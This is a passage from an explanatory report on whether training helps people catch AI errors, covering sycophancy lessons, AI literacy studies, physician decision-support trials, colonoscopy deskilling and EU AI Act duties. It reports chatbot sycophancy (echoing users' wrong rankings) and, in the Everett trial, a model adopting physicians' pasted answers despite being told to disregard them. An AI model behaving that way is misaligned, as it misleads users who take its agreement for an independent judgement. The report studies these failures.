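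### Lessons that change what people do

Koyuturk and colleagues also tested a lesson, which changed participants' conversations with the chatbot more than their results. All 60 participants watched a short video introducing sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned five general tips for writing clear instructions. The other 32 learned more about why to be suspicious of a chatbot's agreement and five ways to counter it, such as keeping their assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism or evidence.

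The sycophancy lesson cut by about three quarters the odds that the model would put a user's wrong item where the user had put it. But the model still repeated just as many of the wrong items, in a different order, and the final rankings were no more accurate. This could even mislead users, who may take the advice for an independent opinion when they no longer see their own list repeated. The study was small, though, and the general video may already have taught both groups part of what they needed.

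The French school workshop that Clerc and colleagues studied is the one most likely to have made people more discriminating. Pupils who attended asked more follow-up questions and accepted fewer of the vague questions that the researchers suggested. When they judged the chatbot's answers, they took more account of whether the question had been precise. However, they were only slightly better overall than the other pupils at telling vague questions from precise ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the change may therefore be that they rejected suggestions more readily, whether vague or precise.

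### Does knowing more about AI improve judgement?

People who know more about AI do not consistently judge it better, and much of the research cannot separate knowledge from confidence. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered two test questions about language models and got an average of 1.08 right. Among those who saw only the one-line warning, people who scored lower reported more trust in chatbots and more confidence in deciding when to use them.

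This correlation may arise because ignorance makes people trusting, because enthusiasts have little interest in how the technology works, or because some people agree with most statements in a survey. By contrast, the cards did cause a change, because the researchers assigned them at random. They lowered trust most among people with low scores, and were associated with greater confidence only among people with high scores. Teaching low scorers more about AI would not necessarily make them respond like high scorers. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 exploratory tests of this kind, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be more than 50%.

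In Jacobs and colleagues' study of antidepressant choices, by contrast, clinicians who said they knew more about machine learning tended to be more confident. The two results may be compatible, because Zhou and colleagues tested people's knowledge while the clinicians rated their own, and people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their judgement.

The same doubt applies to courses that measure success by asking people to rate themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people who had played the part of a language model scored 55.2 on a self-rated scale of AI literacy, against 51.4 for the comparison group. They rated themselves higher even on choosing a tool to program an AI. They may have learned something about choosing tools, or the game may have made them feel more expert in general.

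Rismani and colleagues' experiment with a writing assistant is still the best evidence that knowledge can worsen judgement, but it did not show that overconfidence was the reason.

People's habits of thought may matter more than their knowledge of AI. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting a language model's persuasion. This finding is another correlation, and resisting is useful only when the model is wrong.

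### Courses for a whole population

The best-known public course is probably Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched free online in 2018. More than a million people have signed up, but that figure doesn't measure how they treat a chatbot's answers afterwards. The course explains search, probability, machine learning and neural networks, and ends with AI's effects on society. It is a good introduction, but it came out four years before ChatGPT and mostly teaches the kind of theory that has done least in experiments to help people catch errors.

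A course to teach judgement would spend less time on how models work and more on practice. Students could look up references, some of them invented, ask a chatbot the same question with and without their own guess in it, and compare an agent's report with a list of what they had asked for. They would also need to see the right answer after each exercise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends fitting such lessons to what people already know, and points to games as a way to reach younger users.

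Organizers of a free course with many applicants could measure its effect cheaply. They could let a random half start at once and ask the others to wait a month, then give everyone the same set of chatbot answers to judge, most of them right and a few wrong. The comparison would have to include people who signed up but never finished, since those who complete an online course were probably more careful than average to begin with.

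## When should the system be changed instead of the user?

Developers should change the system whenever it can detect or avoid a failure by itself. Training is for failures that only a user can notice and those that nobody foresaw. Some design changes have improved people's decisions in trials, but researchers have seldom compared them directly with training.

### Why safety engineers put training last

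Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then to guard against it, and only then to warn and instruct the people exposed to it. For a press, the best option is a design that nobody has to reach into, followed by a guard and then a warning sign.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the same order for high-risk systems (law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Under Article 9, developers must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training.

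Training comes last because it has to work every time the hazard appears. Suppose each of 100,000 cars meets a certain fault once a month, and trained drivers handle it correctly 95% of the time. They will still fail 5,000 times a month, whereas a software fix could remove the fault from every car. Training a supervisor also assumes that people can watch a reliable system closely for hours, but the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited suggest they can do so for only about half an hour.

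Some mistakes are design problems, such as the one caused by two blue buttons in the simulated formaldehyde plant. Changing one button's colour would be cheaper and more effective than teaching people to tell the buttons apart.

Developers should also deal with many error regions by changing the system. If a developer can describe a group of cases well enough to teach it to users, software can often recognise those cases too. The program in the French pathology study, for example, could withhold a negative result when its confidence is low, so nobody would have to teach pathologists to ignore such results. It would also withhold some correct results, and the developer would have to check how many.

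### Who gets the blame

A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but that this protects the system at the operator's expense.

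One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining backup pumps.

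Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had tolerated a troublesome pipe for weeks. More training might have helped the operators, but a water gauge would have been better.

Her argument is a reason to be wary of training records. Once a driver has confirmed in a quiz that they are responsible, or a nurse has signed a course attendance sheet, a company can more easily say that they should have known better. That defence would be fairer if the company could also show that people who take its course usually catch the error in question, but few companies could show this today.

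### What design cannot do

The best argument for training is that designers cannot foresee every failure. At Three Mile Island, they had considered the combination of faults that occurred too unlikely to plan for. Someone still has to respond to an unforeseen failure, and a person who has never practised will probably respond badly. Human oversight has a similar role under Article 14 of the AI Act, where it is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the law's other requirements.

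Users can also notice what the machine misses, such as a remark left out of a generated note or a boundary that a car cannot detect. Even when a developer can fix a fault, the fix may take months, and until then users have only a warning to protect them.

But people can also do harm by stepping in. Elish quotes a journalist who covered Three Mile Island and believed that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had left the pumps running. Training for emergencies therefore has to teach people when to leave the automation alone, as well as to stay vigilant.

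### Does attention monitoring replace training?

Attention monitoring guards against distraction without relying on the driver to remember their training. But it cannot make the driver act, as the collisions on Volvo's test track showed.

Training can add to the benefits of attention monitoring, depending on what the training covers. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) compared three groups in a driving simulator, all of which drove with attention monitoring. One group had no training, one learned about situations in which the assistance systems would not work, and one learned about the driver's responsibilities. Only the lesson on responsibilities improved driving behaviour. Training had added benefits in the events it covered.

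This counts against the view that drivers mainly need to know a system's limits. It also suggests that researchers have neglected responsibility as a useful subject, since most of the courses in the National Academies' review left it out. Tesla's quiz question on responsibility looks more sensible as a result, although one easy question is much less than a lesson. Volvo's drivers also had explicit instructions about their responsibilities, so such a lesson can help without making drivers safe. Because every group had monitoring, the experiment can't show how much the monitoring achieved.

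A more radical change would be to swap the roles of the driver and the car. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues argue that people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. In their design, the person keeps driving, an eye tracker watches for distraction, and the computer takes control only if needed. The car doesn't indicate whether the backup is active, which might stop drivers from relying on it.

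Having the person drive, with the automation as a backup, can reduce the number of hazards that both miss. Suppose the automation misses one hazard in 1,000, a bored supervisor misses 20%, and someone who is actually driving misses 5%. If their misses are independent, the person and the car both miss one hazard in 5,000 when the person supervises, and one in 20,000 when the person drives. The drawback is that this arrangement is harder to sell, because people who pay for automation usually want to drive less.

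### Nudging doctors towards the doubtful cases

A system can also flag the answers that need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) reports a trial of this idea. Researchers randomly divided 72 physicians, all of whom had already taken AI training, into two groups. Everyone assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted.

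One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. Each rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The evidence for this cue is better than the evidence for any AI course for clinicians, because the trial randomised the cue itself. The trial also shows that a design change can help people who have already had training. In the similar trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 points would be worthwhile. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models.

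The traffic light may work less well in a hospital than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. If errors were rare, most red lights would probably be false alarms, as most sepsis alerts are. The checking models may also easily spot an error that a researcher has planted but repeat one that language models tend to make. *FailureScope* found that models share many of their failures. A doctor who sees a green light on a shared error might be less likely to catch it than one who sees no light.

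### Should users commit to an answer first?

A recent trial found no advantage in asking users to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, although it is plausible that doing so would make them less likely to adopt its answer without thinking.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers had instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and criticise both. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. The average scores were:

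| | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before consulting the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after consulting the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two ways of working could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

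That does not settle the question, because the AI was usually right. When advice is good, anything that makes people keep their own opinion is likely to lower their scores. The researchers did not insert errors into the advice, so the trial cannot show which order protects better against wrong advice.

The order of answering also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the physician's answers, but it sometimes followed them, so its agreement was not always independent. A better version would hide the physician's answers from the AI until it had given its own.

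Both groups did much better than the physicians who used an ordinary chatbot in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, who scored 76% on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working. They may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with AI (8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), and no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot.

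Answering before consulting the AI has a clear advantage because it leaves a record of what the AI changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. A hospital that kept such records could find the cases in which its AI makes good doctors' answers worse. Answering first would also keep its doctors practising diagnosis.

### Users must still be able to do the task

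Noticing an error is of limited use to someone who can no longer do the work. Suppose a doctor notices 90% of an AI's errors but gets only 60% of those cases right on her own. She will correct 54% of the errors (0.90 × 0.60). Teaching her to notice every error would raise this to 60%, but if practice instead improved her own accuracy to 80%, she would correct 72%.

The best-known evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%)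 after.

The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large for so short a time, especially among experienced doctors. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Critics also noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain some of the decline. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

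Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy, but it means some patients miss out on a useful tool. Hospitals could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, with the AI's markings hidden until they have given their own answers. This would test whether doctors can recognise a growth, but not whether they can steer the camera to find it.

### Who has a legal duty to train users in the EU?

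The AI Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from *deployers*, which use them professionally. Article 4, which has applied to both since February 2, 2025, originally required them to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as far as they could. Now they must only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

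The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), says that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

The duties for high-risk systems are stronger. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles do not apply yet, and they do not cover everyone:

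| User | Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Employee using AI at work, in most settings | Article 4 | February 2, 2025 |
| Operator using AI as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Articles 14 and 26 as well | December 2, 2027 |
| Clinician using AI to triage emergency patients | Articles 14 and 26 as well | December 2, 2027 |
| Clinician using AI in a medical device that counts as high-risk | Articles 14 and 26 as well | August 2, 2028 |
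| Driver of a private car | None; vehicle rules apply instead | – |
| Member of the public using a chatbot at home | None | – |

Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old model for years without coming under Article 26. The Act also leaves out the two groups that are hardest to reach, private drivers and the public.

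### What counts as compliance?

An organisation can comply with Article 4 without showing that its training works. *AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. Organisations should give staff a general understanding of AI and take account of the risks of the systems they use. The regulator recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and checking regularly whether it met its objectives. These steps are optional, and an organisation can produce an attendance list much more easily than evidence that staff learned something.

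Regulators did not ask for such evidence under the stricter wording either. Guidance on the website of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, said that Article 4 did not oblige organisations to measure what employees knew. The law firm CMS warned in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* that organisations that did nothing could still face enforcement by regulators and lawsuits by people affected. The Bundesnetzagentur says that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

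Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for. They suggest three reasons: companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, not to recognise its failures; nobody sets a minimum standard for courses; and the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general population. They recommend developing a better test before introducing a certificate, because a certificate now would mostly reward box-ticking.

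Velasco and colleagues propose that people who oversee high-risk systems have a documented competence assessment at least once a year and whenever the system changes. This fits Article 26 better than an attendance list does, because the article requires competence as well as training. However, the Act does not specify how to demonstrate competence. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, but no similar requirement applies to the people who are supposed to catch the systems' errors.

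Employers could set their own test. For example, a hospital could give each overseer 40 past cases in which the AI was right and 10 in which it was wrong, and count how many of each they handled correctly. If most overseers failed on the same kind of case even after a lesson, the hospital would have good reason to ask the developer to change the system.
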